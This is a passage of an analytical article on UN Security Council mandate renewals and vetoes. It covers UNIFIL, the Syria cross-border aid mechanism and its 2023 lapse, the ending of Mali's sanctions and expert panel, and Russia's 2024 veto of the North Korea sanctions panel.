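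Accounts of the American response conflict. The Times of Israel's *Lebanese PM says proposal in works to keep UNIFIL operating* (2026) reported that Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, said US officials had indicated they could be "open to considering" such an arrangement. On 1 December, Al Bayan's *واشنطن تصطدم بباريس.. من يمسك بالمفاتيح بعد اليونيفيل؟* (2026) reported sharp American opposition to the French plan. The reports could describe different stages of the talks or different parts of the US government.

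In early December, UNIFIL's mandate was still due to end on the 31st. Nearly 11,000 people lived in the border area that Israeli forces had closed off, and UNIFIL was one of the few independent bodies still reporting from there, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2026).

### Why veto threats are hard to count

The voting record is misleading in both cases. It shows a veto of the Bosnia renewal, although the mission continued to its planned end. UNIFIL's last renewal appears as a unanimous adoption, although the Council agreed to close the force because one permanent member insisted. In the estimate of a 1.5% risk per renewal over the past decade, the UNIFIL vote counts as a successful renewal.

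Security Council Report suggests that a think tank or university could keep a record of pocket vetoes by interviewing Council members. Each entry would state whether a draft existed, what it contained, which permanent member made the threat and how. The interviews would sometimes conflict, because one diplomat may take a remark as a threat and another may deny that it was one. A weaker mandate is also poor evidence of a threat by itself, since members may have cut it to save money or because the host government asked them to.

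Comparing the first draft with the final text would miss some threats too. France mentioned withdrawal in its zero draft on UNIFIL, apparently as an overture to the United States, so the American position had influenced the text before the line-by-line talks began. A threat can also stop members from writing a draft at all. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in November 2026 most Council members favoured a short extension for UNIFIL but feared an American veto. If none of them proposes an extension, the UN's records will contain neither a draft nor a veto.

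## Syria cross-border aid: nine years of renewals and a lapse in 2023

From July 2014 to July 2023, the Security Council authorised UN agencies to bring aid into parts of Syria outside government control without asking the government's permission. The country had been in civil war since 2011, and President Bashar al-Assad's government was blocking relief to many areas its opponents held. Each authorisation had an end date, and the last renewal covered one border crossing, down from the original four.

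### What the Council authorised

In February 2014 the Council adopted resolution 2139, which demanded that all sides let aid through. Little changed, and on 14 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2165. Its second paragraph authorised the UN and its partners to use four more crossings: Bab al-Salam and Bab al-Hawa from Turkey, Al Yarubiyah from Iraq and Al-Ramtha from Jordan. The UN had to notify the Syrian authorities but did not need their consent.

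The third paragraph created the UN Monitoring Mechanism. Its staff watched trucks being loaded in the neighbouring countries, and any later customs inspection there, to confirm that the trucks carried only humanitarian supplies. The fifth paragraph set the authority to cross and the monitoring to expire after 180 days. The resolution's other provisions had no end date.

Syria had warned that it would treat aid deliveries without its consent as an "attack", according to Naharnet, a Lebanese news site. Russia, Assad's ally, had insisted through five weeks of talks that his government get some right to monitor the convoys, but the Council assigned the monitoring to the UN. Russia still voted for Resolution 2165. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the text took account of Russia's concerns and contained no automatic mechanism for the use of force, according to the UN's *With Millions of Syrians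 in Need, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2165 (2014)* (2014).

### From four crossings to one

| Adopted | Resolution | Crossings | Term | Vote (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2014 | 2165 | 4 | 180 days | 15–0–0 |
| December 2014 | 2191 | 4 | 12 months | 15–0–0 |
| December 2015 | 2258 | 4 | 12 months | 15–0–0 |
| December 2016 | 2332 | 4 | 12 months | 15–0–0 |
| December 2017 | 2393 | 4 | 12 months | 12–0–3 (Bolivia, China, Russia) |
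| December 2018 | 2449 | 4 | 12 months | 13–0–2 (China, Russia) |
| 10 January 2020 | 2504 | 2 | 6 months | 11–0–4 (China, Russia, UK, US) |
| 11 July 2020 | 2533 | 1 | 12 months | 12–0–3 (China, Dominican Republic, Russia) |
| 9 July 2021 | 2585 | 1 | 6 months plus 6 | 15–0–0 |
| 12 July 2022 | 2642 | 1 | 6 months | 12–0–3 (France, UK, US) |
| 9 January 2023 | 2672 | 1 | 6 months | 15–0–0 |

Russia and China wanted "cross-line" aid instead, delivered from government territory across the front line, which would have given Assad's government control over what reached its opponents. In December 2019 the two countries vetoed a renewal, and a rival Russian draft failed for lack of votes. Three weeks later the Council renewed the authorization for half the previous term and dropped the crossings from Iraq and Jordan. The United States, which wanted more aid, abstained and called the result "wholly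 inadequate".

The next renewal took five votes in five days, as Security Council Report's *August 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) recounts. Belgium and Germany were the penholders.

| Date in July 2020 | Draft by | Crossings | Term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Belgium and Germany | 2 | 12 months | 13–2–0, China and Russia vetoed |
| 8 | Russia | 1 | 6 months | 4–7–4, too few votes |
| 10 | Belgium and Germany | 2 | 6 months | 13–2–0, China and Russia vetoed |
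| 10 | Russia | 1 | 12 months | 4–7–4, too few votes |
| 11 | Belgium and Germany | 1 | 12 months | 12–0–3, adopted |

The adopted text had the same crossing and the same term as the Russian draft that seven members had voted against the evening before, but the majority kept out Russia's request for reports on the harm done by Western sanctions. A Russian amendment on cross-line aid and China's amendments each got eight votes, one too few to pass.

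The loss of Bab al-Salam made deliveries harder. Aid for northern Aleppo now had to come through Bab al-Hawa, travel further on poor roads and cross lines of control, according to the Secretary-General's report to the Council (United Nations, 2020).

In 2021 Russia and the United States agreed between themselves that the mandate would run for six months and then another six, "subject to the issuance of" a report by the Secretary-General. Western members said this meant twelve months. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the second six months would depend on progress on the ground, according to Security Council Report's *August 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021). The mandate ran for the full year.

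Russia vetoed a twelve-month renewal on 8 July 2022, its own six-month draft failed, and the mandate expired on 10 July. Two days later the Council revived it for six months, and any further extension needed a new resolution. France, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained on that vote because they wanted a twelve-month extension, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2022).

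By the summer of 2023, Russia had vetoed four drafts. Each time, the Council had adopted another text within about three weeks, twice after the mandate had expired.

### July 2023, day by day

The mandate was due to expire on 10 July. Brazil and Switzerland, now the penholders, circulated a draft on 29 June that would have kept Bab al-Hawa open for twelve months. Members discussed it on 30 June and again on 3 July, when Russia apparently stayed away. On 5 July the heads of the UN's aid agencies called for a renewal of at least a year, and the next day the penholders put a revised twelve-month text under silence procedure.

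On 7 July, Russia formally objected to the penholders' draft and proposed a six-month renewal instead. Its own draft also asked for a special report on the effects of sanctions and for stronger language on cross-line aid, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2023). Russia and the penholders both put their drafts "in blue", the final form for a vote, that day. The Council postponed the vote, and the penholders spent the weekend talking to other members and to Syria.

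On the morning of 10 July, the ten elected members agreed to back a nine-month renewal, a compromise proposed by the three African members and the United Arab Emirates. Later that day the Emirates passed on a counter-offer from Russia and Syria for six months, then three more if the Syrian government consented in writing. The penholders thought most members would reject this and left it out. They put the nine-month text in blue, the final form for a vote, a few hours before the mandate expired.

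Both proposals could have kept the crossing open for nine months, but Syria could have ended the Russian version after six, in January. That would have given Assad's government a say in a mechanism created to work without its consent.

On the morning of 11 July, thirteen Council members voted for the nine-month draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The Council then voted on Russia's six-month draft, which only Russia and China supported. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. Before the second vote, Nebenzia had said that if the Russian text failed, the mechanism "can as well shut down". *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey* (Lederer, 2023) reported that he also ruled out a technical rollover.

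### Why the fifth veto ended the mandate

Until 2023, Russian vetoes had been part of the bargaining. According to Landgren, Redhal and colleagues (2023) in *The Demise of the Syria Cross-Border Aid Mechanism*, keeping Bab al-Hawa open seemed to suit both Russia and Syria, because each renewal gave them an occasion to attack sanctions and demand more cross-line aid. In 2023, Russia would not keep negotiating after the vote.

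The best explanation is probably the earthquake of 6 February 2023. A week after it, Assad's government allowed the UN to use two crossings from Turkey, Bab al-Salam and Al Ra'ee, for three months, and in May it extended the permission to 13 August. Diplomats began to cite these crossings as a model for what might follow the UN mandate. A lapse no longer had to stop most aid, and it would leave Assad in charge of the border. In the bargaining model, this made a lapse worth more to Russia. When Nebenzia defended the veto, he said that the two crossings were working and that there were ways to help Syrians without the mechanism.

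Relations had also worsened. Landgren and colleagues mention the war in Ukraine, the trouble over the grain deal between the UN and Russia, and Finland's and Sweden's moves to join NATO. These pressures surely made a deal harder, but they can't fully explain the lapse. Russia had been fighting its full-scale war in Ukraine for almost five months when it accepted the July 2022 renewal, and it accepted another in January 2023.

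The other members also behaved differently in 2023. In July 2020 and July 2022, the Council reached a deal by adopting something close to Russia's latest offer, but in 2023 it did not. *What's Behind the Obstruction of Delivering Humanitarian Aid to Syria?*, by the Syrian research centre Jusoor, blames both Russia and the Western permanent members for giving up even though the two drafts were similar. That is a little unfair to the penholders, who kept looking for a compromise after the vote, but the three Western members did vote against a text that would have extended the mandate. Their votes would have been vetoes if the ten elected members had supported the text.

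France argued that aid agencies needed predictability and that a six-month term would run out in midwinter. Two days after the vote, Syria gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months, so the new arrangement also ran out in January, and it lacked Council authority. The Western members could not be sure of this on 11 July. In hindsight, though, the Russian draft looks better than what they got, unless its language on sanctions was more than they could accept.

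### What lapsed and what continued

The UN lost its authority to use Bab al-Hawa without Syrian consent, and the Monitoring Mechanism lost its mandate there. The UN was using Bab al-Salam and Al Ra'ee with Assad's permission, so they stayed open regardless of the vote.

In its letter of 13 July on Bab al-Hawa, Syria required "full cooperation and coordination" with the government. It also made two demands that the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, called unacceptable. The first was that UN staff not communicate with groups Syria regarded as terrorist. One of these, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, controlled most of the north-west, and aid workers could hardly operate there without talking to it. The second was that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise aid distribution. OCHA objected that this would compromise the UN's independence and that neither organisation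 was present in the area.

OCHA accepted that Syria's permission "can be a basis" for lawful deliveries. Syria's ambassador told the Council on 24 July that his government had imposed no conditions, according to the United Nations' *Cross-Border Aid 'Matter of Life, Death for Millions of People'*. By then, no UN truck had used Bab al-Hawa for two weeks.

The two sides settled on terms in letters of 5 and 6 August. OCHA's head, Martin Griffiths, wrote that a role for the Red Cross and the Red Crescent "may be explored when circumstances permit", postponing the demand without refusing it. He also wrote that a version of the Monitoring Mechanism should keep checking aid before it entered Syria. The Syrian ambassador took note of this and extended the permission for the other two crossings to 13 November.

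Monitoring could therefore continue, but Syria could now end it, which it could not do under the Council's mandate. The letters allowed the UN to cross only for as long as Syria kept renewing its permission, and if the trucks stopped, the monitors would have nothing to check. The British ambassador had called the old arrangement "gold standard aid monitoring", and donors feared that without it armed groups or officials would divert the aid.

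### Aid before and after

Lister (2023), in *The UN Syria cross-border aid mandate is dead*, reports that the mechanism had sent about 24,000 trucks into the north-west since July 2021 (roughly 1,000 a month), compared with only 152 that came across the front line. About 85% of the aid came through Bab al-Hawa.

On 10 July 2023, the mandate's last day, 99 trucks crossed from Turkey, 79 of them at Bab al-Hawa. This was three times the usual number, presumably because the UN was stocking up before the deadline. In the next two weeks OCHA counted 18 trucks, all through the crossings that Assad had opened after the earthquake. The earlier average for two weeks was about 460, so deliveries fell by about 96%. Security Council Report gave a figure of 21 trucks for the period after the expiry.

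The stocks reduced the immediate effect of the lapse, and most UN agencies were relying on them in late July. Donors had provided only 12.4% of the money the UN's 2023 plan for Syria required, and in July a lack of funds cut off food aid to up to 2.5 million people across the country. Any rise in hunger that summer would therefore be hard to attribute to the veto alone. UN convoys returned to Bab al-Hawa in September, about ten weeks after the mandate expired.

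### Did the reporting duties survive?

The Council had also asked the Secretary-General to brief it every month and to report at least every 60 days on aid in Syria. Russia argued that these duties had lapsed along with everything else in the earlier resolutions. Other members replied that only the cross-border authority had an end date.

The texts support the second view. The request for reports in resolution 2165 had no end date. In the 2020 renewal, the Council extended the crossings to 10 July 2021 in one paragraph and requested briefings and reports, with no end date, in the next (UN Security Council, 2020). The oldest reporting duty came from resolution 2139, which the Council adopted five months before it authorised any crossing. Russia's better argument is a practical one, that there is little point in reporting on how the UN carries out an authority it no longer has. That argument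 doesn't apply to reports on whether the warring parties were letting aid through.

France, on the other side of the dispute, was inconsistent. Its ambassador said that Russia's veto had also ended the UN's mandate for "early recovery" work, such as repairing water systems and schools. This was close to Russia's reading, that the rest of the resolution expired when the authorization for the crossings did. The position also suited France, which was wary of paying for projects that might strengthen Assad.

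A drafter could have prevented the dispute by adding one sentence saying that the reporting duties would continue whether or not the Council renewed its authorization of the crossings.

### Did the UN need permission at all?

Russia, China and Syria held that aid should enter a country only with its government's consent. They described the mechanism as a temporary exception that the Council should phase out. After Syria gave its permission, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the mechanism "which violated sovereignty and territorial integrity of Syria is officially dead". But Russia had voted for it in 2014, and Churkin said then that he was assured it respected Syria's sovereignty. The Council's decisions also bound Syria, so the mechanism seems to have been lawful while its mandate lasted.

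The opposing view is that the UN never needed the Council's authority to deliver aid across the border. Under the laws of war, relief operations generally need the consent of the state concerned, but the state may not withhold it arbitrarily. In the preamble to resolution 2165, the Council noted the Secretary-General's view that Syria would violate this rule by arbitrarily refusing to open the relevant crossings. Lister, an analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, went further and wrote that leading jurists had shown an "irrefutable" legal basis for aid without any government's consent. He added that Assad's forces had controlled no territory within 50 kilometres of Bab al-Hawa since early 2012.

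A state's unlawful refusal of consent doesn't automatically give others the right to enter, so "irrefutable" is too strong. Some lawyers think it does give them that right, at least when civilians are in desperate need, while others think only the Security Council can override the refusal. The Council's decision to "authorise" the crossings doesn't settle the question, because it may have created a right or merely removed doubts about an existing one.

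The UN acted as though it needed either a resolution or Syria's consent, though the more permissive legal view may have been right. It stopped using Bab al-Hawa when the mandate expired, even though the local authorities were willing to let the trucks in, and returned only after negotiating with Damascus. An aid agency that relied on the permissive view would have risked its staff and its work in government areas, which Assad could have shut down.

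Rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that had controlled the north-west, overthrew Assad in December 2024. The group now led the national government, so the UN no longer had to choose between the consent of Damascus and the cooperation of the people running the north-west. The new authorities let UN aid keep coming through the crossings from Turkey in 2025 without a new Security Council mandate.

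## Mali: sanctions and monitors ended by one vote in 2023

On 30 August 2023, Russia vetoed a resolution that would have renewed the UN sanctions on Mali and the mandate of the Panel of Experts that monitored them. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members voted for it. The sanctions expired the next day and the panel's mandate a month later.

### The sanctions regime of 2017

In 2015 Mali's government signed a peace agreement with two coalitions of armed groups from the north, the Coordination des Mouvements de l'Azawad and the Plateforme. The agreement promised more power and development for the northern regions, and the groups' fighters were to disarm or join the national army. Two years later much of this had not happened, and the signatories were fighting again around the northern town of Kidal. On 9 August 2017 the government asked the Security Council to impose sanctions on anyone obstructing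 the agreement.

The Council did so unanimously on 5 September in resolution 2374, whose text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Those Derailing Mali Peace Process* (2017). Russia voted in favour, but its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, warned that sanctions sometimes made it harder for the parties to negotiate.

The resolution set up a travel ban and an asset freeze that applied only to people and organisations listed by a new sanctions committee. Other states had to refuse listed people entry or transit, and all states had to freeze the funds of those under the asset freeze. The committee could list anyone who broke the ceasefire, obstructed the agreement, attacked peacekeepers, blocked aid or violated human rights. This covered soldiers, officials and foreign fighters as well as rebels. But the committee worked by consensus, so any Council member could keep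 a name off the list.

The Council set the sanctions to run for one year and the panel of up to five experts to run for thirteen months. Later renewals kept the one-month gap, so in 2023 the sanctions were due to expire on 31 August and the panel's mandate on 30 September. The extra month gave the panel little protection, because the Council dealt with both in the same resolution.

### Eight names and weak enforcement

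The committee listed eight people, all from northern Mali, and added nobody after 2019. Three were under the travel ban alone and five were under both measures. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Mali* (Sollazzo, Arka and colleagues, 2023) found that enforcement was patchy. The panel's four experts asked 55 states, regional institutions and private firms what they had done to apply the sanctions, and 21 replied. Several West African governments had trouble getting the list and asked the panel to send it.

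One of the eight, Mohamed Ben Ahmed Mahri, flew from Mali to Niger in April 2022 despite the travel ban, according to the panel. Someone had paid cash for his business-class ticket at a travel agency in Burkina Faso. After the panel contacted the airline, the airline added the sanctions list to its check-in system. The panel also found that Mahri had a bank account in Mali under a shorter version of his name. The UN list did not include that version, so the bank had not frozen the account.

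Company records showed that he still owned a quarter of a firm he claimed to have left. The firm had received about $172,000 from a client that did not know one of the firm's shareholders was under sanctions. The panel suspected that the firm existed mainly to launder money and evade sanctions.

The panel therefore did part of the enforcement as well as reporting on it. If the panel closed, the committee would lose the investigators who had found the missing names and hidden shareholdings.

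### What the panel reported about Malian forces and Wagner

By 2023 Mali had a different government from the one that had asked for sanctions. The army had seized power in coups in 2020 and 2021, and the junta had brought in the Russian private military company Wagner to help fight Islamist insurgents. Wagner had about 1,000 fighters in the country, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

The panel's final report, dated 3 August 2023, described sexual violence by Malian soldiers, their "foreign security partners" and allied militias of traditional hunters known as dozos. The best-known operation took place in Moura, central Mali, in March 2022. The UN human rights office had reported that 58 women and girls there were allegedly subjected to rape or other sexual violence. It also accused Malian troops and Wagner fighters of killing more than 500 people, which Mali rejected, according to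 Human Rights Watch.

The panel had its own evidence from another village, Nia-Ouro, where a joint operation began early on 7 September 2022. It received what it considered verified accounts of rape, of threats of rape in front of children, and of women forced to undress and photographed naked. Most of these incidents happened as the foreign fighters went from house to house looking for men and money. The panel estimated that 12 to 21 women and girls were victims.

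The experts believed that the foreign fighters were using such abuses to spread terror, so that communities and armed groups would be afraid to threaten them. They inferred this motive from the recurring pattern of abuses, and had stronger evidence for the abuses themselves. They presumed the foreigners were Wagner fighters, but had received no evidence of the men's identity, leadership or affiliation. During the panel's visit to Moscow in March 2023, Russian officials confirmed that Wagner was in Mali as a private contractor, and said that a small number of Russian military instructors were at Bamako airport and took no part in operations.

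The experts had to do all of this work from outside Mali, which had revoked their visas in June 2022. The government had answered none of their letters, including requests for access.

Mali accused the panel of going beyond its mandate and of writing "hostile, biased reports". The first charge is weak, because the Council had asked the panel for information on anyone who met the criteria for sanctions, which included human rights violations. As for bias, the experts had credited the government with passing laws to carry out the peace agreement, and held all the signatories responsible for the stalled disarmament. They also documented how armed groups profited from gold, fuel smuggling and illegal checkpoints, and described killings by Islamic State. The lack of a government account was a real weakness in the report, but the government could have supplied one.

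### Three weeks of negotiations

France and the United Arab Emirates, the joint penholders for this renewal, circulated a draft on 11 August. They kept it short to avoid provoking Mali, according to Security Council Report's *Mali* (2023). Several members wanted to restore passages on human rights and sexual violence, but the penholders left them out. When members met to negotiate on 16 August, they received a letter from Mali asking the Council to end the whole sanctions regime.

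The penholders then held talks with individual members and with Mali. Russia proposed changes to the regime's mandate, and the Emirates offered changes to its length and to the number of experts, but neither proposal resolved the disagreement. On 25 August, China and Russia objected to a revised draft under the silence procedure. Four days later, France and the Emirates put a further version in blue, ready for a vote. It acknowledged Mali's request and stressed that the Council was ready to change or lift the sanctions at any time. Russia responded by putting its own draft in blue.

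| | French and Emirati draft | Russian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Travel ban and asset freeze | Renewed to 31 August 2024 | Renewed for one final year |
| Panel of Experts | Renewed to 30 September 2024 | Dissolved immediately |
| Votes for | 13 | 1 (Russia) |
| Votes against | 1 (Russia, a veto) | 1 (Japan) |
| Abstentions | 1 (China) | 13 |

Russia and China wanted closed consultations before the vote on 30 August. The American ambassador, Robert Wood, who was presiding that month, refused because members had already given their views. Nebenzia then asked for a vote on whether to hold the consultations. That vote would have been procedural, so no member could have vetoed it. Wood suspended the meeting and, when it resumed, allowed the consultations, but they changed nothing.

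### The arguments over Mali's consent

Mali's government said in its letter that it wanted the sanctions lifted. It had asked for them in 2017 because the signatories were fighting each other, and it said they no longer were.

Russia based its position on that request. Nebenzia said that the Council had created the regime because Mali asked for it, and that imposing "guardianship" on the country against its authorities' wishes was pointless. He warned that doing so would also damage Mali's cooperation with the UN while the peacekeeping mission, MINUSMA, was leaving at the government's demand. He argued that Russia's draft would keep the sanctions, as the African members wanted, without letting outsiders use them to influence Mali. The United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council’s Failure to Renew Travel* records these remarks. China added that sanctions were a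 means to an end and should not last indefinitely.

Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique, the three African members, supported Russia's request for more time but voted against Russia on the substance. Speaking for all three, Mozambique's ambassador said that they had considered Mali's request and concluded that "at this stage, the measures should continue". During the negotiations they had argued that clashes between the parties were increasing again, so it was the wrong time to remove a safeguard for the peace agreement. Their objection was awkward for Russia, which had presented itself as listening to Africa.

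The African members had the stronger case on the facts. The panel had reported Malian fighter jets flying over areas held by the Coordination, which shot at one of them, and consistent accounts of the group rearming. Mali was also one of the parties whose conduct the sanctions were meant to influence. A government's request for help is a good reason to impose sanctions, but if the government can later end them by objecting, they can restrain only its opponents. The Council did not legally need Mali's consent, since it had imposed the sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind states against their will.

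The United States said Russia wanted to close the panel to suppress the truth about Wagner. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told Reuters that the suspicion resembled "paranoia" and that Russia was upholding Mali's interests, according to VOA.

Russia's draft makes that explanation hard to accept in full. Mali had asked the Council to end both the sanctions and the panel. Russia proposed to keep the sanctions, which affected eight Malians, for another year and to dismiss at once the experts who were reporting on Wagner. Nebenzia could fairly call this a compromise between Mali and its neighbours, but it removed the scrutiny of a Russian company. Russia could instead have proposed ending the sanctions and keeping some reporting, or keeping a smaller panel, as the Emirates seem to have suggested.

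### Why members refused sanctions without monitors

The Russian draft needed nine votes, and no permanent member voted against it. Nine of the thirteen abstentions came from elected members. If eight of those nine had voted yes, the sanctions would have continued for a year, unless France, the United Kingdom or the United States had then vetoed the draft.

Most members saw little value in that outcome. Wood said that sanctions would be ineffective without the panel, and that once MINUSMA had gone, the panel would be the only UN mechanism left to monitor and report on human rights abuses. He said he had voted for the French and Emirati draft because the panel's reports were a central source of information about Mali. Britain refused to support dissolving the panel, and Malta abstained because it thought the measures that the Russian text removed would help Mali. France also objected that Russia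 had put its draft to a vote without negotiation.

Council members had reasons to accept Russia's draft anyway. The sanctions were the Council's main remaining means of putting pressure on the parties to the peace agreement, and another year would have given members time to seek a new panel. Russia had also warned before the vote that there would be "no coming back" if its draft failed. Several members still said they were willing to keep looking for a compromise, perhaps because the panel's mandate had another month to run.

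They probably lost little by refusing. The committee had listed nobody for more than three years, the panel had shown how easily a listed person could evade the measures, and Russia had said the extra year would be the last. Accepting the draft would also have let a permanent member, with the Council's approval, dismiss investigators who were reporting on one of its own companies. The eight people on the list gained the most from the refusal, since they were no longer subject to any UN travel ban or asset freeze under this regime.

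Putting the sanctions and the panel in one resolution could have protected the panel only if Russia had wanted the sanctions enough to accept both. Russia was willing to let the sanctions end, so the combined text gave the penholders no leverage. Separate resolutions might have saved the sanctions, since Russia was prepared to renew them for a year, but Russia could still have vetoed the panel's renewal.

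### Who could still monitor abuses

In September 2023 Human Rights Watch urged Mali to keep working with human rights institutions, including the UN human rights office, the UN independent expert on human rights in Mali and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. It also wanted the African Commission and Mali's National Human Rights Commission to gather evidence of serious abuses together. None of these bodies needed a Security Council mandate to exist, so the veto did not close them. Human Rights Watch was also investigating, and in July it had documented summary executions and enforced disappearances by Malian soldiers and foreign fighters who appeared to be from Wagner.

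Their access was much less secure. In February Mali had expelled the head of MINUSMA's human rights section, accusing him of "subversive actions", and the mission was due to leave by 31 December. MINUSMA had given the panel information and support after the experts lost their visas. Once it left, anyone investigating from abroad would have fewer people inside the country to ask.

Part of the panel's work had no obvious successor among these bodies. Besides recording abuses, the experts traced companies, bank accounts and smuggling routes. They estimated, for instance, that armed groups in the north earned between $36 million and $41.5 million a year from providing security at gold mines. Human rights investigators can establish who attacked a village but do not usually audit the finances of the groups involved, and after September 2023 the Council had no panel on Mali to do so.

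## North Korea: sanctions left in force without their monitors

Mali's sanctions and their monitors ended within a month of each other because both had end dates. The UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so Russia's veto in March 2024 ended only the Panel of Experts that monitored them. States are still legally required to refuse North Korean weapons, among many other obligations, but the Security Council no longer has a panel to investigate violations.

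### Open-ended sanctions and a panel on one-year terms

The Council imposed the first of these sanctions in resolution 1718, after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and last expanded them in 2017. In March 2024 the chair of the sanctions committee (the 1718 Committee) called them "the most comprehensive UN sanctions measures currently in place" (United Nations, 2024). Russia had agreed to ten Council resolutions on North Korea, according to *Russia's Veto* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

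The Council created the panel later, in resolution 1874, after North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009. It had to renew the panel's mandate every year.

The Secretary-General appointed eight experts, always including one from each permanent member, one from Japan and one from South Korea. *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024) calls this arrangement unusual. The experts were supposed to be independent, but diplomats had long suspected that some were not entirely free of their governments.

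The experts could not board ships or compel anyone to answer questions. They worked largely from information that governments sent them about possible violations, analysing it and following up with the states and companies concerned. According to Davenport (2024), in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, they also recommended ways to improve enforcement and identified people and organisations for the committee to sanction.

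The panel produced twenty reports in fifteen years, typically a midterm and a final one each year. A report apparently went to the committee some weeks before the whole Council. In the 2024 draft renewal, for example, the final report was due on 14 February 2025 and had to reach the Council by 21 March. The committee did not have to endorse the report. Because the committee decides by consensus, an endorsement rule would have let any of the fifteen members hold up a report.

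Many governments used the panel's reports to tighten their customs and export controls, and companies used them to check business partners. The panel also pointed out where the sanctions were hurting civilians and recommended relief.

### What the panel found in its last year

The panel's final report, dated 7 March 2024, was 615 pages long, and much of it dealt with ordinary sanctions evasion. The Council caps North Korea's annual petroleum imports, and the panel counted 87 deliveries by North Korean tankers up to the end of September 2023. It estimated that imports had probably reached two or three times the cap, the sixth breach in six years. According to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an assessment on a website specialising in North Korea, 55 states called for action, but Russia and China blocked it.

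The panel also investigated 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, which it thought had earned North Korea about $3 billion over six years. It found that the country was making more of its own missile components but probably still had to buy some solid-fuel materials abroad, a finding export control officers could use directly.

The most sensitive part of the panel's reporting concerned Russia. Sanctions bar North Korea from exporting arms, but governments had told the panel that a Russian ship, the Angara, was carrying ammunition from there. The ship had moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Russia, including 300 that it delivered to a Russian naval facility on 12 September 2023. The panel published information indicating that the cargo was explosive and that trains then took it to a military depot near the front in Ukraine.

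This was strong circumstantial evidence, but 38 North conceded that it had no "irrefutable direct evidence" that the containers held weapons. The panel was also cautious. Green and colleagues note that the panel described the difficulty of getting solid information on the scale of the trade and mentioned an allegation that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean missile system.

The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Council that before its mandate expired, the panel had been reviewing a Ukrainian government report on missile debris found in Ukraine (Global Issues, *Top UN official calls for strict compliance with sanctions on DPR Korea*, 2024). The experts visited Kyiv in April 2024 as part of their last work.

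### Five drafts and a postponed vote

The United States, which drafts the Council's resolutions on North Korea, circulated its first draft on 26 February, about nine weeks before the mandate was due to end. Members held three rounds of talks by 14 March. China and Russia objected to the third draft on 18 March and to the fourth on 21 March, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). The United States finalised a fifth draft and scheduled a vote for 22 March, but postponed it shortly beforehand to allow more talks. The talks produced no new text, so members voted on the fifth draft on 28 March.

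| Proposal | From | In the text put to the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions lapse unless the Council renews them every year | Russia | Council prepared to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025 |
| No midterm report | China | Report kept but made confidential, with an oral briefing for all UN members |
| Committee must endorse the panel's report before the Council receives it | China | Left out |
| Committee reports to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90 | China | Accepted |
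| Panel may report on individual incidents, such as missile launches | South Korea | Panel asked only to keep the committee "informed" of violations |

South Korea made its proposal because some of the experts themselves doubted that they had the authority to report on individual launches.

China got more of what it wanted than Russia did, and this was deliberate. The United States, Japan and South Korea hoped that China would then press Russia not to use its veto, or at least vote for the renewal and isolate Russia. Chinese diplomats replied that they lacked the leverage to stop a veto.

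Thirteen members voted for the renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Malta's delegate said that most members had also supported a technical rollover, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*.

The veto came 33 days before the mandate expired, which left ample time for a second text. After a veto over Bosnia in 2002, members took only minutes to agree on a first short extension. This time, Russia suggested in April that it might propose its own resolution, but it found little support and dropped the idea. An early vote helps the penholder only if the member casting the veto still wants a deal. The panel stopped work on 30 April.

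### Why the United States refused a time limit

Russia used the panel's renewal to press its main demand, which concerned the sanctions themselves. If the United States had agreed, the panel would have continued for another year, but after that Russia or China could have ended both the panel and the sanctions with a single veto. By refusing, the United States lost the panel but kept sanctions that the Council cannot lift without American consent. South Korea's ambassador called the Russian conditions "completely unacceptable".

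In the debate on 28 March, Russia and China spoke of an annual review, which by itself would not have ended the sanctions. Russia vetoed the American text even though it already included such a review, so Russia evidently wanted either an expiry date or no deal.

Green and colleagues think the Russian proposal looked designed to fail, and many diplomats concluded that Russia had always intended to use its veto. The United States could have tested this by offering to set an end date for a few measures that hurt civilians, while leaving the arms embargo open-ended. If Russia had refused that too, its concern for ordinary North Koreans would have been hard to believe.

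The split design made refusal much less damaging than it had been over Mali, where members had to decide whether to keep sanctions without monitors. On North Korea the sanctions continued by default. Analysts disagree about how effective they can be without a panel. 38 North argued that they could no longer be enforced, while CSIS hoped that the G7 group of wealthy democracies and its partners could enforce them together. Because the sanctions remain in force, those governments can still cite a binding Council decision when they stop a shipment.

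### Russia's case against the panel

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, attacked both the sanctions and the panel. He said the sanctions had not achieved their aims or encouraged dialogue, and that they placed a heavy burden on the population. He also said, wrongly, that North Korea was the only country under open-ended sanctions with no provision for changing them. China's representative referred at the same meeting to a "reversal clause" in the North Korean sanctions, and the Council's 2011 sanctions on Libya also had no end date.

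Nebenzia said the panel had become "a weapon" for the West. He said it printed biased information, analysed newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs, and spent its time on trivial matters.

Some of this criticism was fair. The experts depended on information from governments, and the governments with the best intelligence on North Korea were mostly its opponents. In 2021 the Chinese expert took the highly unusual step of adding dissenting footnotes to a report. In 2023 someone leaked a panel report before the Council received it, and Chinese officials took this as a sign that the experts did not respect confidentiality.

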